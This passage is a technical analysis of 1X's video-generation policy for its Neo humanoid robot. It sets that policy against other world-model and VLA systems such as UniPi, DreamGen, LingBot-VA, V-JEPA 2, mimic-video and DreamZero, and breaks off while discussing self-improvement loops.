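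1X describes the correlation between predicted and real performance as high, but gives no coefficient. For the proprioception test, it ran the checkpoints that the evaluator rated most and least promising. Testing only the extremes is an efficient way to look for a trend, but it tends to make a correlation look stronger. 1X also cautions that the size of a predicted performance gap may not match the real one. The evaluator is therefore more useful for choosing which policy to try next than for estimating how often a policy will succeed in someone's home.

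All of these comparisons used EVE. On Neo, 1X reported how accurately the evaluator judged individual Airfryer attempts, but not whether it could pick the better of two policies. The model also had trouble with objects missing from its training data, such as a particular plant. When the robot walked, small errors in its lower-body position added up with every step. Both weaknesses matter more for a walking robot in an unfamiliar home than for EVE at a fixed station.

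### From actions in to actions out

Seven months later, 1X used the same name for a system that worked in the opposite direction.

| | 2024 model | 2025 evaluator | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | EVE | EVE and Neo | Neo |
| Input | Camera frames and actions | Camera frames and actions | One camera frame and a text prompt |
| Output | Video | Video and a success value | Video, from which the IDM infers actions |
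| Purpose | Testing policies | Testing policies | Controlling the robot |

In 2025, 1X regarded text as too vague for an evaluator, which has to show what a particular set of robot movements would do. Its post contrasted exact movements with "loose directives" such as "Grab the mug". In 2026 the vagueness became useful, because a customer who wants a mug doesn't specify the robot's movements and the video model has to fill them in.

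In principle, 1X could have controlled Neo with the evaluator. The software would propose many command sequences, predict the result of each and carry out the one with the highest value. But a few seconds of movement involve dozens of joints and many time steps, so nearly all random proposals would be useless. The 2026 policy avoids this search because it starts from a video of the finished task.

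The change also affects what counts as a good video. In one of 1X's 2025 examples, the evaluator model had no information about a mug in the scene. Given the commands for grasping the mug, it generated a video of the gripper correctly following the commanded path, but closing on empty space where the mug should have been. By contrast, a good video from the 2026 policy has to show the grasp succeeding.

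The two models could therefore complement each other. After the IDM inferred the commands for pulling a tissue, an evaluator could predict their effect and reject them if the tissue would stay in the box. 1X's January post introducing the policy does not mention such a check. It would take extra time, and it would work only if the evaluator had learned from enough failures to recognise a near miss.

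## How do other robot systems use generated video?

When someone asks Neo to open a closed sliding door, the 2026 policy uses a video model to generate a clip of Neo doing so, and the IDM infers the commands. Some other groups generate door videos in advance and train an ordinary policy on them. Others predict only the next fraction of a second, move the robot, and take a new picture. Still others predict a compressed summary of the scene instead of a picture. Researchers can also use a video model to test what a policy would do to the door before any robot touches it.

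### Generate a video, then extract the actions

1X's method goes back to a system called UniPi, described in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from the problem that robots have different joints and take different kinds of commands, so data from one is hard to use on another. But a camera can film any of them, so if the plan is a video, the same planner can serve many robots, and only the IDM has to be specific to each robot.

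UniPi, by Du and colleagues, needs video of the actual door in front of the robot, but video models of the time could only generate a generic sliding door. The researchers first took an already trained model and forced its opening frame to match the camera image, but the later frames drifted away from it. Training the model with the image as an input worked better. They also supplied the image again for every frame the model generated, which kept the scene consistent. UniPi first generates a few widely spaced frames, such as the hand on the handle and the door half open, and then fills in the frames between them.

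The main test used a simulated arm with blocks, bowls and plates. When told to put a red block to the right of a cyan one, for example, the arm had to pick up a white block, dip it in the correct bowl to paint it red, and set it down beside the cyan block. Du and colleagues trained the video model on 200,000 example videos and held back 30% of the instructions for testing. On those, UniPi succeeded 60.1% of the time when it had to put a block in a given place and 46.1% when it had to position one block relative to another. The best results from four other methods were 13.2% and 9.6%.

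Those methods predate most of today's VLAs, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current alternatives. UniPi's results on new instructions are more informative. It placed blocks about as well as it did with familiar instructions (59.1%) and was only moderately worse at positioning them (53.2%). But the new instructions used the same blocks in the same simulated world, and Neo's move from tabletop recordings to a sliding door is a much bigger step.

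UniPi's IDM was a small network that Du and colleagues said could learn from a separate and possibly poor set of recordings. 1X later applied the same idea by leaving its IDM recordings unfiltered. Du and colleagues also described generating a new plan after every action, but they used open-loop control in all their experiments to save computing time. The January policy has the same limitation and must generate a new clip for every request.

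### Generate the training data

NVIDIA's DreamGen does most of that computing during training. Jang and colleagues adapt a video model to a robot, generate clips of it doing new tasks, and use an IDM to label the clips with commands. They then train a separate policy on the labelled clips as if an operator had recorded them, and the robot runs only this policy.

To prepare Neo for sliding doors this way, 1X could start from pictures of many closed doors, generate a thousand clips of Neo opening them, and train a policy on the results. In a customer's home, Neo could then start moving almost immediately and correct its reach from new camera images. But if the customer asked for a task 1X had not generated clips of, Neo would have to rely on whatever the policy had learned from other tasks. The 2026 policy, by contrast, can generate a clip for a new task when the customer asks for it.

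A bad clip also does more harm when a robot executes it than when developers use it as training data. If the clip shows a door sliding open before Neo's fingers reach it, a robot executing that clip will fail. In a training set, the same clip is one wrong example among many, and developers have time to find and remove it.

Jang and colleagues tested DreamGen on a humanoid whose own recordings covered only picking and placing. After training on generated clips, it could perform 22 new behaviours. Its average score on new behaviours rose from 11.2% to 43.2% in familiar surroundings, and from 0% to 28.5% in unfamiliar ones. The robot was still far from reliable, but the generated clips must have contained much usable information about movement.

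1X added a depth backbone when it adapted DreamGen's IDM, which makes sense because on Neo the IDM's output goes straight to the arm. A 3 cm error in the estimated reach could make the fingers miss the door handle. In DreamGen, the output is training data, so errors in different clips can partly cancel out as the policy learns from all of them.

### Predict a moment, move, and look again

LingBot-VA, from the robotics company Robbyant, plans the door opening one short stretch at a time. *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, describes a version that first predicts a short video of the fingers reaching the handle, then infers 16 commands that would produce this motion. The robot carries them out, and the real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's record. The model uses this updated record to make its next prediction, so if the fingers slipped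 off the handle, the prediction starts from images that show the slip.

In simplified notation, each round consists of two steps:

zₜ₊₁ ~ p(zₜ₊₁ | z₀, …, zₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, c)

aₜ ~ g(aₜ | zₜ₊₁, z₀, …, zₜ, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, c)

Here z is a compressed picture, a is a group of commands and c is the instruction. The second line is still inverse dynamics, as in UniPi and the 2026 policy, but it uses much more than two frames. It also takes the instruction as input, so a word like "gently" can affect the commands directly as well as through the video.

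The record of past images also works as a memory. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the robot opens the right-hand one of two boxes, finds it empty, and then has to open the left one. A policy without memory has a 50% chance of opening the empty box again. A robot at a door might need to remember that it has already undone the latch.

Each round takes about half a second on a single graphics card, partly because LingBot-VA stops removing noise from its images before they are finished. It can do this because Li and colleagues trained the part that produces the commands to work from images that still contain noise. Cutting the number of noise-removal steps from 25 to 15 barely changed the success rate in simulation, from 92.93% to 92.91%, and on the real robot they used only five.

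The real-robot tests used 50 demonstrations and 20 attempts for each task. LingBot-VA completed a ten-step breakfast in 75% of attempts, picked up and inserted screws in 70%, opened a parcel with a knife in 65%, inserted tubes in 40% and folded a shirt in 35%. Many of these tasks are far longer than anything in 1X's January tests, but the robot had examples of each one. To prepare it for the sliding door, an operator would probably have to open the door about 50 times. In Li and colleagues' simulated tests, the most similar task was opening a microwave, which LingBot-VA did in 75% of attempts with a fixed layout and 85% with a varied one.

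### Computing while the arm moves

If the robot stops for half a second after every short movement, the door will open in jerks. The obvious remedy is to compute the next commands while the arm carries out the current ones. But the model then has to start from a guess about how the current movement will end. Li and colleagues compared three ways of handling this across 50 simulated tasks:

| How the model runs | All tasks | Tasks with three steps |
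|---|---|---|
| The robot waits for each prediction | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| The model predicts during movement and corrects its record with real images | 90.4% | 85.6% |
| The model predicts during movement without this correction | 74.3% | 32.9% |

If the door sticks and there is no correction, the model still records the door as half open and generates a smooth, convincing video of it sliding further. More of these errors build up in longer tasks, which would explain the collapse on tasks with three steps.

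Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, made the corrected version central to LingBot-VA 2.0. While the robot pulls the handle, the model uses the latest real images and the commands in progress to predict the resulting picture, then infers the next commands from that prediction. When the real picture arrives, it replaces the predicted one before the next round begins. Zhang and colleagues trained the model specifically to predict what the scene will look like after a known set of commands.

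They also cut the time for each round from 927 milliseconds to 142. Training the model to remove noise in two steps, instead of five for video and ten for commands, reduced it to 466 milliseconds. The rest of the reduction came from using less precise arithmetic, handling the record of past images more efficiently and repeating less preparation.

Zhang and colleagues give the resulting speed as 225 Hz, which is the number of commands the model produces per second. It produces them in rounds of 32, each taking 142 milliseconds, so it takes in new images at most about seven times a second. The robot reacts more slowly still, because the commands for the next round are already being computed when something goes wrong. If it carries out 50 commands a second, as in Li and colleagues' simulations, a round lasts 0.64 seconds. A slip during one round can't affect the commands until the round after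 next. The delay would therefore be between 0.64 and 1.28 seconds, which is short enough to go back for a door handle but too long to catch a falling glass.

Average success in simulation rose only slightly, from 92.2% with the first LingBot-VA to 93.6%. Training was also a much larger job, because Zhang and colleagues started from scratch instead of adapting an existing video generator. They used web images and video, robot recordings and thousands of hours of egocentric video. They object that ordinary generators produce all frames of a clip together, so earlier frames can depend on later ones, whereas a robot that has to respond to new images needs a model that works strictly forward in time. The dependence on later frames matters little to 1X as long as Neo finishes each clip before taking a new picture, but it could become a problem once the company adds replanning.

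### Plan without drawing pictures

Since a blurred prediction is enough to control an arm, some developers don't generate the finished picture. *Genie Envisioner* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tools from the robot maker AgiBot, including a policy called GE-Act. GE-Act's video model runs a single round of noise removal. A second, much smaller network turns the video model's internal features into 54 commands, enough for 1.8 seconds of movement. This takes 200 milliseconds on a graphics card mounted on the robot.

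GE-Act is therefore very fast, but Li and colleagues found it much less capable than LingBot-VA. Given the same demonstrations, it completed none of its 20 attempts at making breakfast and none at the screw, shirt or parcel tasks, though it did complete parts of each task. Li and colleagues were testing a competitor's system, so they may not have got its best performance.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, on more than a million hours of internet video. The model turns each image into a list of features and learns to predict the features of hidden parts of the video. It doesn't predict pixels, so it can't generate images of the future, but it can ignore details that are impossible to predict and irrelevant to the task, such as the exact pattern of light on a glass door.

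For robot control, the researchers added a predictor trained on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. It takes the features of the current image, z, and a possible movement, a, and predicts the features that would follow. The robot also receives a picture of the goal, with features z*. The software then looks for the movement

a* = argmin ‖P(z, a) − z*‖

which means the one whose predicted result P(z, a) is closest to the goal.

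To have the robot open the sliding door, someone would have to give it a picture of the door open, since this version takes its goal as an image instead of a sentence. The software would try hundreds of small arm movements in the predictor, then try variations of the most promising ones. The robot would make the best movement, take a new picture and start again. If the arm began far from the handle, it might also need pictures of the steps in between. Assran and colleagues provided these for picking up an object and placing it elsewhere.

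V-JEPA 2 uses this kind of search to plan for one arm with a gripper, one short movement at a time. The search would be much harder with all of Neo's joints. In two laboratories that its robot data did not cover, V-JEPA 2 picked up and correctly placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, compared with about four minutes for the same search with a model that generates video.

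Skipping the pixels saves a lot of computing, but computing one small movement still takes 16 seconds, longer than the 12 seconds 1X needs for a whole clip. Skipping them also removes a useful check, because a person can look at a clip of Neo lifting the whole tissue box and reject it, but can't spot the same mistake in a list of features.

### Test policies in generated video

Genie Envisioner includes a simulator, GE-Sim, which generates video from commands, as 1X's 2025 evaluator does. For the sliding door, the policy being tested outputs its first arm movements, and GE-Sim generates video of the result. The policy receives the generated images as if they came from a camera and outputs its next movements.

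Liao and colleagues convert each command into a picture for the video model. A coloured circle marks where the gripper should be, and its shade shows how far open the gripper is. They mostly measure the quality of the generated video, such as whether the gripper follows the intended path. These measurements don't show whether a policy that succeeds in the simulator also succeeds on a robot.

*GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) fills that gap. It describes a new version, trained on thousands of hours of robot data, including failed attempts, and compares it with reality on six tasks such as folding towels, pouring water and pulling out a plug. A VLA called π0.5 attempted each task 20 times on a real robot and then again in the simulator from matching starting points. The simulated outcome agreed with the real one in 81% of attempts, compared with 63% for Ctrl-World, another simulator.

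With 120 attempts in all, an 18-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Ctrl-World also showed failures for three quarters of the attempts that succeeded in reality, so simulators don't always err towards success as 1X's evaluator did. By the same arithmetic used for the 2025 evaluator, about 2.6 simulated attempts can replace a real one at 81% accuracy.

The overall success rates in the simulator and on the robot differed by no more than one percentage point. This small gap can overstate the simulator's accuracy, because a simulator that wrongly passes ten attempts and wrongly fails ten others still gets the total right. The remaining errors are most visible in tasks that depend on contact, including pulling out the plug. A sliding door that sticks would probably be difficult for the same reason.

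GE-Sim 2.0 adds a prediction of the arm's actual joint positions, which many policies take as an input. When a door resists, the arm lags behind its commands, so its actual positions differ from the commanded ones. A simulator that only generates video has to supply the commanded positions, as if the door had not resisted. Agreement with reality rose from 74% to 81% with this addition, though with 120 attempts a gain of this size could be due to chance.

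The system also includes a model that classifies each simulated attempt as a success or failure. It classified 79% of generated videos and 87% of real ones correctly, but only 60% of real towel-folding videos. Of the nine earlier simulators in the paper's comparison, only 1X's 2025 evaluator has such a scoring function.

Speed matters because a useful test may involve thousands of attempts. GE-Sim 2.0 generates 25 frames in 2.3 seconds on one data-centre processor, and it can skip frames so that those 25 cover as much time as 100 ordinary ones. Newer simulators and interactive models for robot manipulation include *RoboWorld* (2026) and *GeniWorld* (2026).

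A simulator can also produce training data, as DreamGen does, but it doesn't need an IDM because the policy has already supplied the commands. GE-Sim 2.0 kept the simulated attempts that scored well and trained π0.5 on them together with the policy's original data. Average success on three real tasks rose from 41.7% to 56.7%. If each task's rate comes from 20 attempts, successes rose from 25 to 34 out of 60, or about 1.7 standard errors, so the method looks promising but the evidence is still limited.

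### What is 1X's own?

1X shares its basic method and its depth-based IDM with other systems, but humanoid bodies are less common in this field. Du and colleagues' main test used a simulated arm, V-JEPA 2 controlled one real arm, and LingBot-VA and Genie Envisioner mostly used pairs of arms with grippers. DreamGen ran on a humanoid with hands, but that robot executed a separate policy, whereas Neo carries out the generated video itself. All eight of 1X's January tasks mainly use the arms and hands, so they provide little evidence about whether video can also guide the rest of the body.

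The claim about needing little robot data holds up against most of these systems, but not all:

| System | General robot data | Examples of the tested task | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 policy | 400–470 hours | None for seven of eight tasks | 12 seconds for 5 seconds of movement |
| LingBot-VA | About 16,000 hours | 50 | 0.5 seconds for 16 commands |
| GE-Act | 2,967 hours | 250 on a new type of robot | 0.2 seconds for 54 commands |
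| V-JEPA 2 | Under 62 hours | None | 16 seconds for one small movement |

V-JEPA 2 used much less robot data than 1X and also needed no examples from the test sites. But it moved cups and boxes with a single gripper, and recordings of robot arms contain many similar movements. Neo's tasks with a sliding door and a shirt were much less similar to those in its own recordings.

An experiment by Liao and colleagues makes 1X's result more surprising. They used 305 demonstrations to train GE-Act to put a red cylinder in a paper cup. When the video model had first learned from nearly 3,000 hours of robot recordings, the robot succeeded in up to 89% of attempts. Without that stage, it succeeded in at most 30%, and when training started from a general video model, it almost never succeeded.

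1X also started from a general video model and adapted it with only 70 hours of robot recordings. The difference may come from its larger model, the egocentric video, or the separately trained IDM, which didn't have to learn to interpret a video model's internal features. Nobody has published a test that separates these explanations. 1X could start by training its video model on several hundred more hours of Neo's recordings and checking whether Neo opens the sliding door more often.

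## Does learning from video beat predicting actions directly?

1X's case for the 2026 policy is also a case against VLAs. It has three steps:

1. VLAs inherit knowledge of objects and words from images and text, but not of how things move.
2. Video models learn how things move.
3. A policy built on a video model therefore needs less robot data, and can make movements that are missing from that data.

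On this account, a VLA learning to iron can recognise the iron and the shirt but has to learn the strokes from recordings of a robot ironing, whereas a video model has already learned them from footage of people. 1X names Physical Intelligence's π0.6, Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 as examples of VLAs. It has not published a test of any of them on Neo, so the evidence has to come from other robots.

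### Can VLAs learn about motion?

The first step is a fair description of how VLAs are usually trained. A VLA learns what objects are from images and text, but it learns about physics only from robot actions, as the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports how this can go wrong. Most VLAs became unreliable at simulated tasks they had nearly mastered when details such as the camera angle or the robot's starting position changed. Almost all ignored the instruction, and some just repeated a memorised path.

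VLAs can learn from video as well as still images. Wei and colleagues' VLA learned from 829 hours of egocentric video, and *EgoStudy* (2026) describes training both a VLA and a world-action model on such footage. Engineers can also train a VLA to predict what will happen next. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares four ways of doing this, and all four beat a version that predicted only actions, in both familiar and altered scenes.

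So the first step is true of many VLAs, but it isn't a limit of VLAs in general. The same result still supports 1X's underlying point, because learning to predict the future improved the policies.

### Does a picture contain the force?

The second step, turning the video into action, is weakest where force matters, because video barely shows how hard a hand is pressing. Neo could copy the motion of ironing perfectly but press too lightly to remove the creases.

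Force sensors may be less necessary than this suggests. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require force sensing. Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras.

This is good evidence that a robot can do such tasks by sight, but not that it can learn them from ordinary video. An operator first demonstrates each task hundreds of times, and the recordings include the operator's commands, so the policy can learn how far the operator tried to push the knife into the bread. Footage of a person making a sandwich doesn't include that information.

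### The mimic-video comparison

In *mimic-video*, Pai, Achenbach and colleagues ran one of the closest-matched comparisons of the two approaches. To build their policy, they adapted Cosmos-Predict2, a 2-billion-parameter video model from NVIDIA, to video of the robot. They then froze the model and trained a separate 500-million-parameter action decoder.

When the robot needs to act, the video model starts generating video of the future but stops after a single partial pass, while the video is still noise. The decoder turns the network's internal features at that point into about three seconds of commands. It does the same job as 1X's IDM but never receives a finished frame.

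For comparison, the researchers built a "π0.5-style" VLA from PaliGemma, a model trained on images and text, and gave it the same type of decoder and equivalent training data. It lacks the large robot dataset behind the real π0.5 and uses one camera instead of several. These choices make the test a fair comparison of the two kinds of backbone, but it gives little evidence of how mimic-video would do against the real π0.5.

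| Test | mimic-video | VLA |
|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER-Bridge (simulation, four tasks) | 46.9% | 35.4% |
| LIBERO (simulation, 30 tasks) | 93.9% | 85.9% |
| Real robot: package onto a conveyor belt | 92.6% | 60.7% |
| Real robot: tape measure into a box, box onto the belt | 72.2% | 22.2% |

SIMPLER-Bridge is the only one of these meant to test generalisation to unseen tasks, and it gives the weakest evidence. The percentages are consistent with 24 attempts per task, which would mean 45 successes against 34 out of 96, a difference that could be luck. Tuning the noise level for each task raised mimic-video's result to 56.3%, but choosing a setting by its test score inflates that score.

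The claim of tenfold data efficiency comes from LIBERO, which has 50 demonstrations per task. With a tenth of those demonstrations, mimic-video's decoder matched the best result of the VLA's decoder. With one demonstration per task, it still succeeded 77% of the time. The claim covers only recordings with commands, and the video model had separately learned from video of these tasks.

The claim that mimic-video converges twice as fast refers to the number of training updates. Pai and colleagues put each update at 3.8 quadrillion operations, 69 times the VLA's 55 trillion, so half as many updates would still take about 35 times the computing. They argue that the extra computing is worthwhile because demonstrations are scarcer than computing power. It probably is worthwhile for a company in 1X's position, but there is no reason to expect training to finish sooner.

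On the real robot, which had two arms with humanlike hands, each decoder learned from roughly two hours of demonstrations or less. With the tape measure, the video-based policy succeeded in 39 of 54 attempts and the VLA in 12, a difference far beyond chance. (No number of successes in 54 attempts gives the VLA's 60.7% on the other task, so either the number of attempts differed or the figure is wrong.) Missing cameras may explain some of the gap. Adding wrist cameras to a much simpler policy raised its success with the tape measure from 11.0% to 42.6%, so a VLA with all its usual cameras might have done considerably better.

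Pai and colleagues also gave the decoder features from real video of the task being completed. The success rate was then nearly perfect, even with a video model they had not adapted to the robot. For these tasks, at least, the video contained enough information to work out the commands.

Other results also suggest that models that learn from video need less robot data. The world-action model in *Flex-π* (2026) succeeded in 94.6% of attempts at 50 simulated tasks. The best VLA succeeded in 93.9%, after pretraining on about 38,100 hours of data, 76 times as much as the world-action model used.

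Web video alone is not enough, however. *OpenWAM* (2026) reports that training a video model further on robot video, before teaching it any actions, raised success by 29 to 34 percentage points. That stage needs no commands, but it does need robot footage. Its benefit may level off fairly early. In *XPACE* (2026), the first eighth of the video-only training produced about two thirds of the full improvement.

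### DreamZero and unfamiliar movements

NVIDIA's DreamZero provides the best support for 1X's claim about new movements. It has 14 billion parameters, like 1X's video model, but generates video and commands together instead of passing finished frames to a separate IDM.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* describes training DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperated recordings of a two-armed robot in homes, shops, offices and other places. NVIDIA also trained two VLAs, π0.5 and its own GR00T N1.6, on the same recordings, each with and without earlier training on thousands of hours of other robot data. It tested every model in new surroundings with new objects, and each row below covers 80 attempts per model.

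| Average progress through the task | DreamZero | Best VLA with earlier robot training | VLAs without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 62.2% | 27.4% | Near 0% |
| Ten unfamiliar tasks | 39.5% | 16.3% | Under 1% |

The unfamiliar tasks included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces, which involve the kind of movements 1X has in mind. But the scores gave credit for partial progress. On a different robot arm, where NVIDIA also counted completed tasks, DreamZero finished 9 of 40 attempts at unfamiliar tasks, compared with 5 for GR00T and 3 for π0.5. With so few attempts, the lead over GR00T could be luck.

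The VLAs' near-zero scores are also somewhat suspect. In a smaller experiment, VLAs of two sizes made no progress on easy picking and placing, while DreamZero averaged 50%. NVIDIA says this is because VLAs need many repetitions of each task and cannot learn from such varied recordings. That may be right, but Figure's Helix learned to pick things up from a similar amount of data, so a VLA that learns nothing from 500 hours may have been trained in an unsuitable way.

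When NVIDIA gave all the models 12 to 40 hours of practice on a particular task, DreamZero's lead mostly disappeared. It was clearly ahead at packing fruit but about level at folding shirts and clearing tables. This fits 1X's argument, which implies that video helps most where robot data is missing.

NVIDIA also added 12 minutes of egocentric video of people doing nine of the unfamiliar tasks. Progress rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. The standard errors are 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the gain is only about 1.2 times its own standard error, and a larger test is needed to confirm it.

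NVIDIA chose the tasks in its own tests, but DreamZero has also been rated on RoboArena, a public benchmark that uses real robots. In April 2026 DreamZero had a rating of 1750 and π0.5 had 1622, according to NVIDIA. If the ratings work as they do in chess, DreamZero would win about 68% of direct comparisons with π0.5.

### Tests that favour VLAs

*OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a different project from the one with the same name above, found almost the reverse of what 1X predicts. In simulation, world-action models did better on familiar tasks, while VLAs did better in unfamiliar conditions. The cleanest comparison is between StarVLA and a world-action model, Fast-WAM, neither of which had extra training on robot data. On the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus, StarVLA succeeded 74.1% of the time and Fast-WAM 51.5%. When only the camera moved, the figures were 52.5% and 16.4%.

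Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict pixels is easily disrupted when many pixels change at once, and that its errors build up over the frames it predicts. This would be a problem for Neo, whose cameras move with it from room to room. But LIBERO-Plus tests known tasks under new conditions, whereas 1X's claim is mainly about new movements, and a policy could be good at one and bad at the other.

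The details of a design can matter more than which family it belongs to. *Faster-WAM* (2026) describes a policy that uses the same video model as Fast-WAM but scored 26.8 points higher on LIBERO-Plus, at 78.3%. That gap is larger than the one between Fast-WAM and StarVLA. The real π0.5 scored 85.7%.

Wang and colleagues also found the opposite ranking on a real one-armed robot. Their world-action model succeeded in 99 of 120 attempts, LingBot-VA in 93 and π0.5 in 66. They conclude that neither approach is clearly better, and that enough varied data can make up for the weaknesses of either.

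In *Imagination Needs the Right History*, Pei (2026) trained a VLA and a world-action model on the same 7.9 hours of demonstrations of a robot mixing a drink, then measured how far each model's planned hand positions were from those in recordings it had not trained on. The world-action model, given a dense record of the last 1.6 seconds, was 1.9 mm more accurate than the VLA, which saw only the current picture. A third model, trained like the world-action model but without predicting video, was 0.8 mm less accurate than the world-action model, so learning to predict video accounts for part of the lead.

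But a robot connected in the usual way sends only one new picture per request. With that sparser history, the world-action model lost its advantage in position, even after Pei trained it for those conditions. It also took 308 milliseconds to respond, compared with 100 for the VLA. By the time its commands arrived, the scene had changed, and the VLA was 4.0 mm more accurate. Pei calculates that the world-action model would have to respond within 133 milliseconds to match the VLA's accuracy.

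These errors were measured on recordings, and a robot that keeps correcting itself might tolerate a 4 mm error. Pei also did not give the VLA the dense history. The result on delays applies less to the January policy than one might expect, because Neo stands still while it waits, so its starting picture is usually still accurate. The result will apply more once 1X adds replanning, because every new clip will then have to begin from a moving arm.

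### Is the clip necessary?

Learning from video may matter more than generating it. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a policy that predicts video during training but outputs commands directly when the robot runs. The policy nearly matched LingBot-VA in simulation, although NVIDIA's reviewer was not yet convinced by simulated results alone. *Video-Action Models for Data-Efficient Industrial Manipulation* (2026) cites an earlier test of such a policy, in which removing video from training hurt performance more than skipping video generation at run time.

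In *mimic-video*'s simulated tests, success was highest when the decoder worked from almost pure noise, and lower when the video model completed the picture. Pai and colleagues suggest that a finished picture leads the decoder to follow small mistakes in the video, such as a misplaced finger, while the early features contain the general plan.

The 2026 policy depends on finished frames. This lets a person inspect a clip and reject it, and it lets 1X train the IDM without changing the video model. It is less clear whether the frames make Neo better at ironing. *Flex-π* found that generating video helped when instructions or object layouts changed, but predicting actions directly worked better when cameras, lighting or backgrounds changed.

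### Computing time

| System | Computing time | Hardware | Movement planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 policy | 12 s | Several GPUs | 5 s |
| DreamZero, first version | 5.7 s | One GPU | 1.6 s |
| DreamZero, fastest version | 0.15 s | Two data-centre GPUs | 1.6 s |
| mimic-video | 1.3 s | One consumer GPU | 3 s |
| Pei's world-action model | 0.31 s | One consumer GPU | 2 s |
| Pei's VLA | 0.10 s | One consumer GPU | 2 s |

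DreamZero shows that a video model of this size can run quickly. NVIDIA made it 38 times faster by splitting the work between processors, reusing intermediate results, using less precise arithmetic and cutting the noise-removal steps to one. However, going from four steps to one reduced progress at clearing a table from 83% to 74%, and to 52% when the model had no special training for using a single step.

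VLAs still need less computing power. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* says they can produce new plans more than 20 times a second on consumer hardware, while DreamZero produces seven a second on two expensive processors. But smaller world-action models are catching up. *ResWAM* (2026) reports a computing time of 92 milliseconds, about the same as Pei's VLA.

If someone bumps the ironing board, a policy that observes the scene every 0.15 seconds might react in time to save the shirt, whereas the January policy would finish acting out its generated clip before responding.

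Learning from video also takes more computing. NVIDIA says video produces sequences roughly ten times as long as those a VLA processes, and estimates that training a model like DreamZero from scratch takes about seven times as much computing as training an efficient small VLA. 1X avoided most of that computing in January by starting from an existing video model.

### Why 96%, 61% and 30% cannot be ranked

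Some of the highest success rates come from companies that build on language models. Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that, in a proof of concept, a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. By comparison, Neo pulled a tissue from its box 30% of the time.

Results from the earlier Gemini Robotics 2 show how much success rates depend on the task. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, which repeats the company's own figures, a humanoid with dexterous hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 36% at screwing one in and 32% at a task with a dustpan. A company that reported only the first result would seem far ahead of one that reported only the last. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid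 across the room*, the model also controls the whole body, including walking and crouching. None of 1X's January tests required whole-body control of this kind.

A production line also differs from a home because the same kinds of parts arrive in much the same way, and engineers can prepare the robot for them. 1X chose most of its tasks because Neo had no recordings of them. A fair comparison would test both policies with the same car parts and tissue box, on the same robot, after the same amount of practice.

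General-purpose language models can now also control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. That is remarkable for a model not built as a robot policy, but a simulation includes hazards such as slippery floors only if someone programs them in.

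Such a result also depends on how much of the robot's control the language model handles. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that already knew how to move. The score in the second case partly measures the controller, whereas 1X's policy has to produce the joint commands itself.

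### Policies that do both

The newest models make the choice between video and VLAs less stark. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, as NVIDIA describes it, is a VLA with a world model attached. With a sliding door, for example, the world model could generate a picture of the door half open, and the VLA would output the commands to get from the current view to that picture. This step is close to inverse dynamics. The approach made training faster and improved the robot's ability to follow complicated instructions, and some tasks failed without it.

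Sereact, a robotics company, uses a world model as a planner in its Cortex 2.0 system. The system predicts several possible futures, scores each for progress, risk and efficiency, and acts on the best. This resembles 1X's experiment with eight clips, except that software makes the choice instead of a person.

Other hybrids use information about the future only in training. Being-H0.7 learned from 200,000 hours of egocentric video and 15,000 hours of robot demonstrations. During training, one part of the model receives a compressed summary of what happens next, and another part learns to predict that summary from the present. The finished policy keeps only the predicting part, so it never has to generate video. *Think Like a World Model, Act Like a VLA* (2026) similarly aims to transfer what a large world model has learned into a compact policy.

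1X already has the parts for its own hybrid, since Neo also runs Redwood, 1X's vision-language model. The video model could generate one picture of the open door, and Redwood could work towards it while checking the camera as the door moves. A single picture should take much less time to generate than a five-second clip, but it wouldn't show how the hand gets there, which is what 1X wanted to learn from video. This approach would therefore probably work better for doors than for ironing.

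## Can Neo teach itself?

1X thinks the 2026 policy can be useful before it is reliable. In the January post, 1X wrote that succeeding at least some of the time at many different tasks "provides the lever to unlock self-improvement". If Neo can open a sliding door one time in twenty, it can keep trying, and 1X can train the model on those attempts without an operator demonstrating anything. A better model then succeeds more often and produces better data, in a cycle the company calls a flywheel.

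In its press release, 1X described self-teaching as a current ability, writing that the model enables Neo "to collect its own data and master new capabilities autonomously". Børnich was more careful in the same release, calling it a starting point. 1X has not published results of Neo teaching itself, such as its success rate at a task before and after practising it. The evidence that this could work comes from other robots.

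### One turn of the loop

For the tissue box, one turn would go roughly like this:

1. A person or a language model picks a task for Neo to practise. Failing at it must not do any damage.
2. The video model generates a clip of Neo pulling a tissue. At least some of its clips have to contain a motion that would work.
3. Neo carries out the commands that the IDM infers. Afterwards, somebody has to put the scene back in order, unless Neo can do it.
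4. A judge, human or software, looks at the camera recording and decides whether Neo succeeded.
5. 1X adds the attempt to the training data and retrains the model, ideally in a way that uses failures too.

In retraining, the IDM can learn from both failed and successful attempts. But the video model would learn to generate failures if it trained on them unlabelled, so it would need either the successful attempts alone or captions that describe what went wrong. 1X has not said which it would use.

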